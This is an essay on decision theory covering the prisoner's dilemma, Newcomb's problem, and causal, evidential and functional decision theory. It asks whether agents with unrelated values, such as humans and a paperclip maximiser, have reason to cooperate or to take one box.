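# Cooperation between agents with unrelated values in one-shot games and Newcomb-style predictions

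## The prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about them

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, one person can take either a closed box or both the closed box and a visible thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the thousand. In both puzzles, a short argument supports defecting or taking both boxes, yet people who ignore that argument can end up with more. Philosophers have built rival theories of rational choice around this conflict.

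Both puzzles get harder when the parties have unrelated values, meaning that neither one's goals depend on what the other wants, as with a human and a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips. Any reason they have to cooperate must come from something other than goodwill.

### The game

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, usually get credit for discovering the game. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. In the usual telling, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both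 confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

The story is optional. All the game needs is four payoffs in the right order, and the simplest choice is 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Call this the running game. The player's payoff comes first in each cell:

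| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gains exactly 1 whatever the partner does, so it is said to dominate cooperating. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow this argument get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The two payoffs in a cell add up to 4, 3 or 2, so choosing between outcomes by tossing coins can't give both players more than 2 on average.

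A player can use the dominance argument without knowing the partner's payoffs or assuming that the partner is rational. The argument does require a one-shot game with no reputation effects or later punishment, because players in a repeated game can reward or punish earlier moves. After reading a draft of Flood and Dresher's report, John Nash told them that although their subjects had not defected in all hundred rounds, this did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round.

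### What the numbers stand for

The payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that rank outcomes by everything an agent cares about, which may include the welfare of others. Prison terms and sums of money are at best a rough guide to utility. If a suspect would rather serve ten years than let an accomplice serve them, the prison terms may look like a prisoner's dilemma when the utilities do not. But once the utilities are given as 3, 2, 1 and 0, one can't object that a player might be kind, because the numbers already reflect any kindness.

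Utilities need not be selfish. Two people who work for different charities can face a prisoner's dilemma over a grant. A payoff of 3 for one player also need not represent the same amount of anything as a payoff of 3 for the other, because the dominance argument compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. The argument therefore still applies when the players' values are unrelated and there may be no common scale for weighing, say, human lives against paperclips.

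The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary exchange of caps. Bill's cap is blue but he likes red better, and Rose's is red but she likes blue better. Each would rather have two caps than one, and each must decide separately whether to hand over a cap. Suppose each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, and that the values add. If they swap, each gets 2. If both keep their caps, each gets 1. If only one gives up a cap, the giver gets 0 and the other player gets 3. These are the payoffs of the running game.

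Dominance depends only on the order of the four payoffs. When a player weighs probabilities, the gaps between the payoffs matter too, so a payoff of 2 must be worth exactly as much to the player as an even chance of 3 or 1.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

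| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

How reliable does the predictor have to be before one-boxing looks better? Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for either choice, and let dollars stand in for utilities. An agent who one-boxes gets the million if the forecast was right. An agent who two-boxes gets the million only if the forecast was wrong, but gets the thousand for certain. The expected values, conditional on each choice, are:

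One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 0.5005, because 2p × $1,000,000 then exceeds $1,001,000. At exactly 0.5005, each choice is worth $500,500. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

So the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The agent estimates how likely the forecast is to be right given that they take the thousand, and how likely it is to be right given that they decline it. The average of these two estimates must exceed the threshold, so Lewis did not need to assume that the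 predictor is equally good at predicting both choices. If a million is worth only ten times as much to the agent as a thousand, r is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.55.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so the choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If that box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more either way, so it dominates. Lewis accepted this argument no matter how reliable the predictor is, reasoning that whether the agent gets the million doesn't depend on whether they take the thousand.

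Dominance arguments can go wrong, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so it is better not to study. The argument fails because passing depends on studying, and a dominance argument is safe only where the columns of the table do not depend on the choice of row. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box do not depend causally on the choice, but they correlate strongly with it. Theories of choice disagree about whether such a correlation should count.

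### Three readings of "if"

On all three main theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability that it would occur if the agent did the act, then adds up the results. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the theories as different interpretations of that "if". The interpretation usually makes no difference, because the only things that correlate with an act are things it causes. It matters in cases with predictors and copies, whose behaviour correlates with the act without being caused by it.

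Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability. In the formula below, a is an act, o an outcome and U the utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Put loosely, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Richard Jeffrey set the theory out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Newcomb's problem its sums are the ones above, $990,000 against $11,000 at 99% reliability, so a follower of EDT takes one box. (The formula has nothing to say about an act to which the agent gives probability zero, so an agent already certain of two-boxing could not use it to consider the alternative.)

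For the second test, suppose that the partner in the running game is an exact copy of the player. The copy is in another room, with no channel between them, and cares as little about the player's payoff as the player does about the copy's. Given that the player cooperates, the copy also cooperates and the player gets 2. Given that the player defects, the copy also defects and the player gets only 1, so a follower of EDT cooperates.

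Causal decision theory (CDT) came out of dissatisfaction with that reading. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the trouble with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. On learning that a sensible person took the $1, one would suspect a good reason for it, perhaps a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if that person had taken the $1 without any such reason, the result would simply have been $99 less. For CDT the second thought is the one that should guide action. Robert Stalnaker proposed the fix in a 1972 letter to Lewis: replace the conditional probability with the probability that an outcome would follow if the agent were to do the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published the idea in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and Lewis produced their own versions soon after. A modern way to write it borrows the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

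EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

To evaluate do(a), the agent imagines setting the act to a directly, updates whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed. The forecast was made before the act, so it doesn't change. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes for any value of q.

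The same reasoning applies to the dilemma against a copy. Let q now be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is, so the player defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1, even if the player foresaw this outcome. Causal theorists hold that cooperating would be evidence that the copy cooperates but would not cause it to, and that a rational agent should not give up any payoff for such evidence.

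Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, keep the "do" operator and change what it operates on. The agent imagines setting the output of its own decision procedure, and not merely the movement of its own body:

Choose the a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for expected value, P for the agent's beliefs, x for what it has observed, and G for a graph of causal and logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares explain logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336, though neither influences the other. A predictor's accurate model of an agent is related to the agent in the same way. So when the agent imagines its procedure returning "one box", it must imagine the forecast changing to match, and the expected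 values are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Against a copy, which runs the same procedure, they are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An agent that follows FDT therefore takes one box and cooperates with its copy. Forerunners of the theory include Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory and proposals by Wei Dai and Gary Drescher.

EDT and FDT agree on both tests, so it takes another case to tell them apart. In the smoking lesion problem, which Skyrms devised, smoking is harmless. A lesion in an artery makes people love smoking, and the same lesion usually gives them lung cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke. On the standard version of EDT the agent abstains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A follower of CDT smokes, since abstaining protects nobody. So does a follower of FDT: the lesion contains no model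 of the agent's reasoning, and so the cancer would not change with the output of the procedure. (Refinements of EDT by Jeffrey and by Ellery Eells also permit smoking, but at the price of two-boxing.)

FDT therefore depends heavily on the graph G, and nobody has a general method for drawing it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone can make good sense of supposing that a mathematical function has a different output from the one it has.

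### Who is right about the boxes

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists agree that they do, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. They argue that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people, and that a rational person in it starts at a disadvantage and can only make the best of it. They can also concede that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives. On this position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the act of leaving $1,000 behind is still a mistake.

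Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that the game is rigged by distinguishing rewards for how people decide from rewards for what they predictably choose. They agree that a predictor who paid only people who always pick the alphabetically first option would prove nothing in favour of alphabetical choice. Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who will predictably take one box, for whatever reason, and any agent can do that. This seems a fair answer to the charge, but it does not address the causal theorist's main point that the thousand is still available at the moment of choice.

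Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 1,071 respondents gave a view. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 39% of them accepting or leaning toward two boxes, 31% toward one, and 31% giving some other answer (a few chose more than one answer). Another 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Two-boxing was much more popular among the 48 decision theorists who answered, with 73% favouring it and 21% favouring one box.

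None of the three formulas contains a term for the other party's utility. The case for defecting uses only the player's own four payoffs. The case for one-boxing uses the predictor's track record, and the problem is the same whether the predictor is a philanthropist or a machine with no interest in money. The copy is a harder case. It can be indifferent to the player's payoff and still be certain to make the same choice, but part of what makes it a copy is that it has the same sort of goals and reasons about them in the same way. A paperclip maximiser is not a copy of any human, so if its choice is going to track a human's, something other than shared goals has to explain why. The question for every argument for cooperating with it is therefore where, if anywhere, the other party's goals appear in it.

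## What sympathy does to a prisoner's dilemma, and a version without it

One way out of a prisoner's dilemma is for the players to care about each other. Suppose each player's utility is their own payoff plus w times their partner's. A player with w = 0 is indifferent to the partner's payoff, and one with w = 1 cares about it as much as their own. Economists often model altruism this way, as Hashidate does in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026). Sympathy here means any positive w, whether or not the player feels warmly toward the partner.

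In the running game, the player's utilities become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 + 2w | 3w |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 + w |

If the partner cooperates, the player gets 2 + 2w by cooperating and 3 by defecting, since defecting leaves the partner with nothing. Cooperating is therefore better when w is more than 1/2. If the partner defects, the player gets 3w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so cooperating is again better when w is more than 1/2. The two thresholds match because, whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, for a net value of 2w − 1.

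Once w exceeds 1/2, cooperating dominates defecting, so two players who care this much about each other both cooperate and there is no dilemma. With a smaller w, the dilemma remains but is milder. At w = 1/4, defecting gains 1/2 instead of 1, so other reasons to cooperate, such as a correlation between the two choices, have less to outweigh.

Sympathy on one side is not enough for mutual cooperation. A player whose w is 3/4 will cooperate even with a partner who is certain to defect, because the player values cooperating at 3w, or 2.25, and defecting at 1 + w, or 1.75. The player then gets a payoff of 0 and the partner gets 3. The player prefers this outcome to mutual defection, but such a choice is a poor model for dealing with paperclip maximisers.

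The two thresholds can differ in other games. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. In Hashidate's formulas, the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) when the partner cooperates and (P − S)/(T − P) when the partner defects. Each is the player's gain from defecting divided by the partner's loss from it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4. A player with a w of 1/2 would then defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector, because cooperating with a defector raises the partner's payoff by 4 and lowers the player's own by only 1. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the thresholds are 1/3 and 1, and the same player would rather do whatever the partner does. Moderate sympathy turns that dilemma into a coordination problem in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

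### The exchange rate inside w

The formula adds one agent's payoff to a fraction of another's, so both payoffs must be in the same unit. Years in prison roughly provide one, but utilities don't, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged. If the partner's payoffs in the running game were 30, 20, 10 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating would lower the player's payoff by 1 and raise the partner's by 20. The threshold for w would fall from 1/2 to 1/20, although nothing about either agent would have changed.

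Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use a related measure. They add a multiple of the players' total payoff to each player's own payoff, and look for the smallest multiple at which there is a highest-total outcome that no player wants to leave unilaterally. For a dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, this multiple is 1. Each player then counts their own payoff twice and the partner's once, which is equivalent to w = 1/2. Apt and Schäfer prove that multiplying everybody's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the smallest multiple.

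Their proof doesn't cover rescaling only one player's payoffs, which can change which outcome has the highest total. If the partner's payoffs are multiplied by ten, mutual cooperation totals 22, but the outcome in which the player cooperates and the partner defects totals 30. An impartial person who accepted that scale would want the partner to exploit the player. So before two agents can agree on which outcome has the highest total, somebody has to decide how much a unit of one agent's payoff is worth in units of the other's.

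The threshold also depends on how the payoffs are measured. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, a 2026 paper, applies the weight to their logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so we add 1 to every payoff in the running game to get 4, 3, 2 and 1. Without logarithms, the threshold is still 1/2. With them, cooperating with a cooperator becomes worthwhile at a w of about 0.26, while cooperating with a defector requires a w of 1.

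People can still sympathise with one another, and they make rough comparisons between their own losses and other people's all the time. But a figure such as 1/2 is meaningful only if the two agents have a shared scale for their losses, and agents with unrelated values may not have one.

### Lives against paperclips

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls the usual story of the two prisoners "fake" because it relies on readers pretending that they don't care about an accomplice. In his telling, each suspect faces a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two to the accomplice's. A lone testifier therefore serves no time, two silent suspects serve one year each, two testifiers serve two years each, and a lone silent suspect serves three. Subtracting the years served from 3 gives the payoffs of the running game. A suspect who minds the accomplice's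 years in prison more than half as much as their own should therefore stay silent.

Yudkowsky says that telling people to imagine themselves perfectly selfish doesn't work, just as it doesn't work to tell a jury to forget how events turned out. He thinks that people have an inborn sense of fairness, honour and sympathy because their ancestors played the dilemma over and over. Most people therefore don't wholeheartedly prefer cheating a cooperator to cooperating with one, even when cheating would get them more, though they still prefer defecting to letting someone cheat them. For such people the main question is whether the other player feels the same way. In the running game, w alone cannot produce this pattern, because both preferences switch at the same value of w. A sense of fairness could, since it gives people a reason to treat cooperators and defectors differently.

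So Yudkowsky looked for a partner that nobody would feel for. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance S can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can turn the same substance into paperclips. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can neither offer to make some on Earth nor threaten to destroy any. The two sides have never met and never will again. Each has one chance to seize more of the substance before the link between the dimensions collapses, but seizing it destroys some of it. The results are:

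| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

The payoffs are the same as in the running game, counted in billions of lives for the humans and in paperclips for the maximiser. If the humans defect, they save another billion people whatever the maximiser does. But if both sides defect, a billion more people die than if both had cooperated, and the maximiser gets one paperclip instead of two.

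In this case w is the number of lives, in billions, that humans would give up for one of the maximiser's paperclips. Cooperating saves a billion fewer lives than defecting and yields two more paperclips, so sympathy would be a reason to cooperate only for someone who thought a paperclip worth more than 500 million lives. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the maximiser feels neither pleasure nor pain and would not feel betrayed, so there is no suffering to sympathise with. He says he chose the numbers to make readers indignant at the thought of trading lives for paperclips.

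The new story removes the sympathy that can pull readers of the prison story toward cooperating, but it also gives them a strong moral reason to defect. A reader who feels sure that humans should defect may be reacting with indignation about the billion patients, without having thought about how the maximiser will choose. If a reader still wants to cooperate, though, kindness to the maximiser can't be the reason.

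### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that the entries in a payoff table should include everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate. He wrote that most textbooks and lecturers explain this correctly, but students keep misunderstanding it. Yudkowsky answered that this was his complaint. He said the standard illustration presents the entries as if they were money or years in prison, and telling students that they are utilities does little until they see a case where the numbers really are close to the utilities. Hanson agreed that the new example made the finer point clearer, but he would still start an introductory course with the prisoners, because beginners need something simple and vivid.

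They were disagreeing about teaching, since both accepted that the utilities already reflect any sympathy. Players who care about each other can still end up with the utilities of a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked backwards from a table of utilities to the outcomes that would produce it for such players. The same method works for the running game. Suppose that w is 1/2 for both players, mutual cooperation gives each of them 4/3, mutual defection gives each of them 2/3, and a lone defector gains 4 while the partner loses 2. Adding half of the partner's payoff to each player's own gives utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 again. Two fairly kind people would then face a true prisoner's dilemma, because the temptation to defect outweighs their kindness. The commenter noticed that this is impossible when both players weigh the two payoffs equally. Each outcome then has the same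 utility for both players, so none can be worth 3 to one and 0 to the other.

Yudkowsky's side of the exchange matters more for interpreting intuitions about the game. Someone who says that cooperating with the other prisoner just seems right may only have a w above 1/2. Their intuition is poor evidence that a person with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 should cooperate. The same caution applies to experiments that pay people in money.

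Several readers took the paperclip example as an argument for defecting. One argued that a partner who cares nothing for human lives is more likely to defect, and more likely still if it knows that humans care nothing for paperclips, so humans must defect. But the dominance argument doesn't depend on how likely the maximiser is to cooperate. The maximiser's indifference would matter to someone who had expected its choice to match the human one, because it gives them a reason to doubt that. Another commenter said they agreed that humans should defect, and Yudkowsky replied, "I didn't say I would defect." His post had ended with a question addressed to anyone who prides themselves on cooperating in the ordinary version.

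### Acting against one's own ranking

Caring about the other player is only one way morality might affect the choice. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised economists for leaving too little room for the other ways. According to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005), his argument depends on distinguishing between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives.

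Sen's sympathy is narrower than w, since someone can put positive weight on a stranger's payoff and feel nothing. Peacock (2019) explains in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that Sen's term means another person's situation directly affects one's own welfare, as when knowing about the torture of others makes one sick. Sen therefore thought that acting on sympathy was "in an important sense egoistic", since helping other people also makes the sympathetic person feel better. Peacock adds, and this seems right, that someone can take pleasure in another's good fortune without having helped for the sake of that pleasure.

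A person who hears about the torture calmly, but thinks it wrong and acts to stop it, is moved by commitment rather than sympathy. On Peacock's reading, the reason for the choice makes it commitment, whether or not the person also expects to feel better afterwards. Sen describes commitment as involving choice against one's own preferences. In the running game, a committed player would rank the outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0, with all their sympathy already included, and still cooperate because they think it wrong to take advantage of a partner.

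Many economists would answer that such a person has left something out of their utilities. One could put it back as a penalty, k, for defecting. Against a cooperator, the player would then get 2 by cooperating and 3 − k by defecting. Against a defector, the player would get 0 by cooperating and 1 − k by defecting. Cooperating dominates once k is more than 1, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears just as it did with a large w. The choice between this description and Sen's is partly a matter of bookkeeping. In both, the scruple is about what the player does, not how much the partner gets, so it needs no exchange rate between the two agents' payoffs and could apply to a partner whose goals are worthless.

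### What the maximiser leaves in place

The paperclip case therefore removes sympathy, but it does not obviously remove every moral reason to cooperate. The two sides have never met, so nobody has made the maximiser a promise or owes it a favour, and it has no feelings to hurt. Fairness is harder to dismiss, because humans can get the substance only by working with the maximiser, and some people may think that partners in a joint project owe each other a share, whatever they want it for. Yudkowsky thinks cooperating doesn't even seem fair, since humans would sacrifice so much for so small a gain to the maximiser. But the gain is small only by human standards, because two paperclips instead of none is most of what the maximiser could hope for. How to be fair between agents with such unequal stakes is a separate problem.

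Even if a duty of fairness remains, the negotiator must weigh it against the duty to save people. A suspect in the prison story who stays loyal to an accomplice gives up a year of their own life, but in the paperclip story a billion patients would bear the consequences of the negotiator's scruples, which they may not share. A commitment to fairness would have to be remarkably strong to justify that. It also wouldn't make the maximiser cooperate, and if humans cooperate out of principle while the maximiser defects, nobody is cured.

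The duty to the patients can also favour cooperating, though. If the maximiser will make the same choice as the humans, cooperating saves two billion people and defecting saves one billion. Someone who cares only about the number of survivors then has a reason to cooperate, provided they take this connection between the choices into account, as followers of EDT do. Two kinds of connection could give them that reason without any sympathy.

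One possible basis for cooperation is a correlation between the two sides' decisions. They might reason in similar ways about similar problems, so a human who decides to cooperate learns something about what the maximiser is likely to decide. Neither side needs specific knowledge of the other. The correlation is strongest between exact copies and could be too weak to matter between very different minds.

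The other is reciprocity, which depends on prediction. Suppose the maximiser can predict what humans will do and cooperates only if it expects them to cooperate. The two sides' choices can then match because the forecast is accurate, even if they think in entirely different ways. Humans would have no reason to cooperate with a perfect predictor that always defects, or with a conditional cooperator whose forecasts are no better than guesses.

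The line between correlation from shared structure and reciprocity is not always sharp. If evolution gave people a habit of treating strangers decently because strangers tended to respond in kind, the habit works somewhat like a prediction made long ago, and it is unclear whether it counts as shared structure or reciprocity. The distinction is still useful for alien partners because the two depend on different facts. Correlation requires the maximiser to make decisions the way humans do, while reciprocity requires it to understand humans and have a reason to make its cooperation conditional on theirs. That reason could be getting more paperclips, because if humans also cooperate only with partners they predict will cooperate, and predict well, the maximiser can expect two paperclips from cooperating and one from defecting.

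## Whether an agent with alien values should take one box

A paperclip maximiser that cooperates because its partner can predict it must already respond to predictions. Newcomb's problem tests this more simply, because it involves only one agent's payoffs. The transparent box holds 1,000 paperclips. The predictor makes a million more and puts them in the opaque box, but only if it predicts that the maximiser will leave the thousand behind.

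What happens to the transparent box after the agent leaves it matters more for a paperclip maximiser than for a human. People want to have the money, whereas the maximiser wants paperclips to exist and doesn't care who has them. If the thousand paperclips in the box survived, the maximiser would lose nothing by one-boxing. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the transparent box vanishes when the agent leaves it, so the maximiser faces the same problem as a human.

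With p again as the probability that the forecast is right, one-boxing leads by (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 paperclips, so the threshold is still 0.5005. Now multiply all the maximiser's utilities by a positive number a and add a constant b. The lead becomes:

a × [(2p − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000]

The constant cancels, and multiplying by a doesn't change the sign, so the threshold stays at 0.5005 whether a paperclip counts for one unit of utility or a billion. This threshold depends on only one agent's utility, unlike the threshold for sympathy, which changed with the scale because it compared the utilities of two agents.

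The ratio between the prizes matters, as in Lewis's general threshold. For many people, the utility of a million dollars is much less than a thousand times the utility of a thousand dollars. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, suggests adjusting the sums until the utilities have the intended ratio. If the prizes are paperclips, a maximiser that values every paperclip equally needs no adjustment, so it fits the problem better than most humans.

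As in the human version, the calculation doesn't include the predictor's goals. Neal stipulates that participants don't care about the predictor's wealth. If the predictor had a stake in the choice, the problem would become a two-player game. Otherwise, its goals matter only as evidence about how it fills the boxes.

### Where each theory leaves the argument

The case for one-boxing has four premises:

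1. The maximiser should take the option with the higher expected number of paperclips.
2. To work out that number for an option, it should use the probability that the opaque box is full given that it takes that option.
3. Given everything the maximiser knows, the forecast is right with probability p whichever option it takes.
4. p is above 0.5005.

The disagreements about whether to take one box don't depend on human values. Followers of CDT reject the use of conditional probabilities. Followers of EDT accept it, but may deny that the predictor's general accuracy applies to their own case. Followers of FDT get the same answer as followers of EDT only if the prediction depends on their decision procedure.

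The premise about accuracy is harder to satisfy than it looks. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A philosophy graduate student takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and goes home with $1,000. She mentions that Cassandra asked only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. Neal points out that if nearly all such students two-box, and she knows it, she can work out that the box is empty before she chooses. The 99% accuracy rate then no longer applies to her, and a follower of EDT in her place would two-box too.

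Alien values could create a similar difficulty. In Yudkowsky's version, the predictor has been right about all hundred people it has tested. If it did this by sorting them by upbringing or education, its record is little evidence that it can predict a machine from another dimension. Neal raises the same worry about unusual people. If a predictor is right 90% of the time, someone may suspect that they are in the other 10%, but this is harder to believe if it is right 99.99% of the time. On any of the three theories, a maximiser with no evidence that the predictor understands maximisers should take both boxes. Its values would affect the choice only by making the predictor's record less relevant.

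### Whether values and decision theory are independent

The formulas for CDT, EDT and FDT accept any utilities as input. A programmer could in principle build a paperclip maximiser or a philanthropist that follows any of the three. If so, wanting paperclips does not by itself favour taking one box or two.

But an agent might value the act of two-boxing itself, perhaps as a ritual, and count it as worth v extra paperclips. With p at 0.99, the expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 979,000 − v, so if v is more than 979,000, the agent takes both boxes even if it follows EDT or FDT. If v is more than 999,000, it does so even when the predictor is perfect. Conversely, an agent that follows CDT would take one box if it disliked two-boxing by more than 1,000 paperclips' worth. Neal rules out such cases by requiring that utility depend only on the payout. That seems the right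 way to state the problem, but it means that one-boxing is good advice only for agents that care about what is in the boxes.

Schwarz would change what an agent wants rather than give it a new decision theory. His agent would still follow causal decision theory, but it might, for example, have enough pride to refuse blackmail whatever the consequences. He accepts that this agent would still take both boxes, but thinks this hardly matters because Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. The method wouldn't work for a pure paperclip maximiser, which would stop being one if it acquired pride.

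If a change of values and a change of decision theory can produce the same choice, it may be unclear which change an agent has undergone. Vladimir Nesov and Yudkowsky argued about this online in 2009, using the example of an AI that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. The AI has a causal reason to turn itself into a one-boxer before future predictors examine it, because doing so would cause them to fill the box. It has no such reason if the predictor made its forecast before the rewriting. Nesov suggested describing the rewritten AI as a follower of timeless decision theory with distorted preferences.

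Yudkowsky objected that an AI that follows CDT and leaves with a thousand dollars is simply losing, not acting on a preference for that amount. If this counted as a preference, he argued, the word would also apply to ripples on a pond. Nesov replied that he meant only the AI's successor, which might, for example, prefer the thousand in any Newcomb's problem set up before midnight on 15 October 2060 and behave sensibly in later ones. Yudkowsky still thought that describing the behavior as a preference was a step backward. He argued that anyone who treats people as perfect reasoners with strange preferences will mistake their errors for preferences.

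Offering the agent a choice between a thousand paperclips and a million, with no predictor, can distinguish the two descriptions. A maximiser that follows CDT would take the million, whereas an agent that preferred the smaller number would take the thousand. Nesov's description is consistent with taking the million only because the preference he imagined concerns the date of the experiment. Almost any behaviour will fit almost any decision theory if utilities may refer to dates and forecasts. When utilities may refer only to the number of paperclips, a behaviour can fail to fit a decision theory, so the maximiser's decision theory is a fact about it separate from its values.

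### Omicron

In an essay about whether a superintelligence would spare anything for humanity, Nate Soares gives an example to correct the common misunderstanding that one-boxers are simply fond of taking one box. He imagines that Omega, Yudkowsky's predictor, has a little sister, Omicron, who puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, whatever the chooser is going to do. An agent that follows FDT or one of its relatives takes both boxes, because leaving the thousand would gain it nothing.

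The calculation is easy to generalise. Let f₁ be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, and f₂ the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. One-boxing is better when:

f₁ − f₂ > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

Decision theories differ on what "if" means in two probabilities: that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, and that it is full if the agent takes both. With Omicron, both probabilities are 1 on any reading, so the difference between them is zero and the agent should take both boxes. With Newcomb's predictor and an accuracy p of 0.99, the difference is 0.98 under EDT and FDT.

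A predictor can also be highly accurate overall without giving an agent any reason to take one box. Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing that high overall accuracy needn't mean high accuracy for each choice. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right 99% of the time, yet it fills the box for everyone, as Omicron does. A maximiser therefore needs to know how often the predictor is right about people who take both boxes.

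The maximiser could also exploit a predictor that forecasts whichever act is more probable, if it had a randomising device whose results nobody could foresee. By taking one box with probability 0.51, it would ensure that the opaque box was full and could expect 1,000,490 paperclips, more than a committed one-boxer gets. Nozick blocked this by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds that restriction unmotivated, but mentions an alternative from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent has of taking one box. A follower of EDT then does best by taking one box with certainty, so randomising gains it nothing.

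### If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?

Causal decision theorists usually say that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis wrote in 1981 that he had never had a choice about whether to get the million.

The philosopher James Joyce gave a fuller answer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. In it, Rachel takes the thousand and Irene refuses it. Rachel says she knew she was the type who takes the money, and the predictor knew it too, so a thousand was the most she was going to get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel admits she does, but denies that this makes refusing the thousand a good choice, because what she is wishing for is Irene's options.

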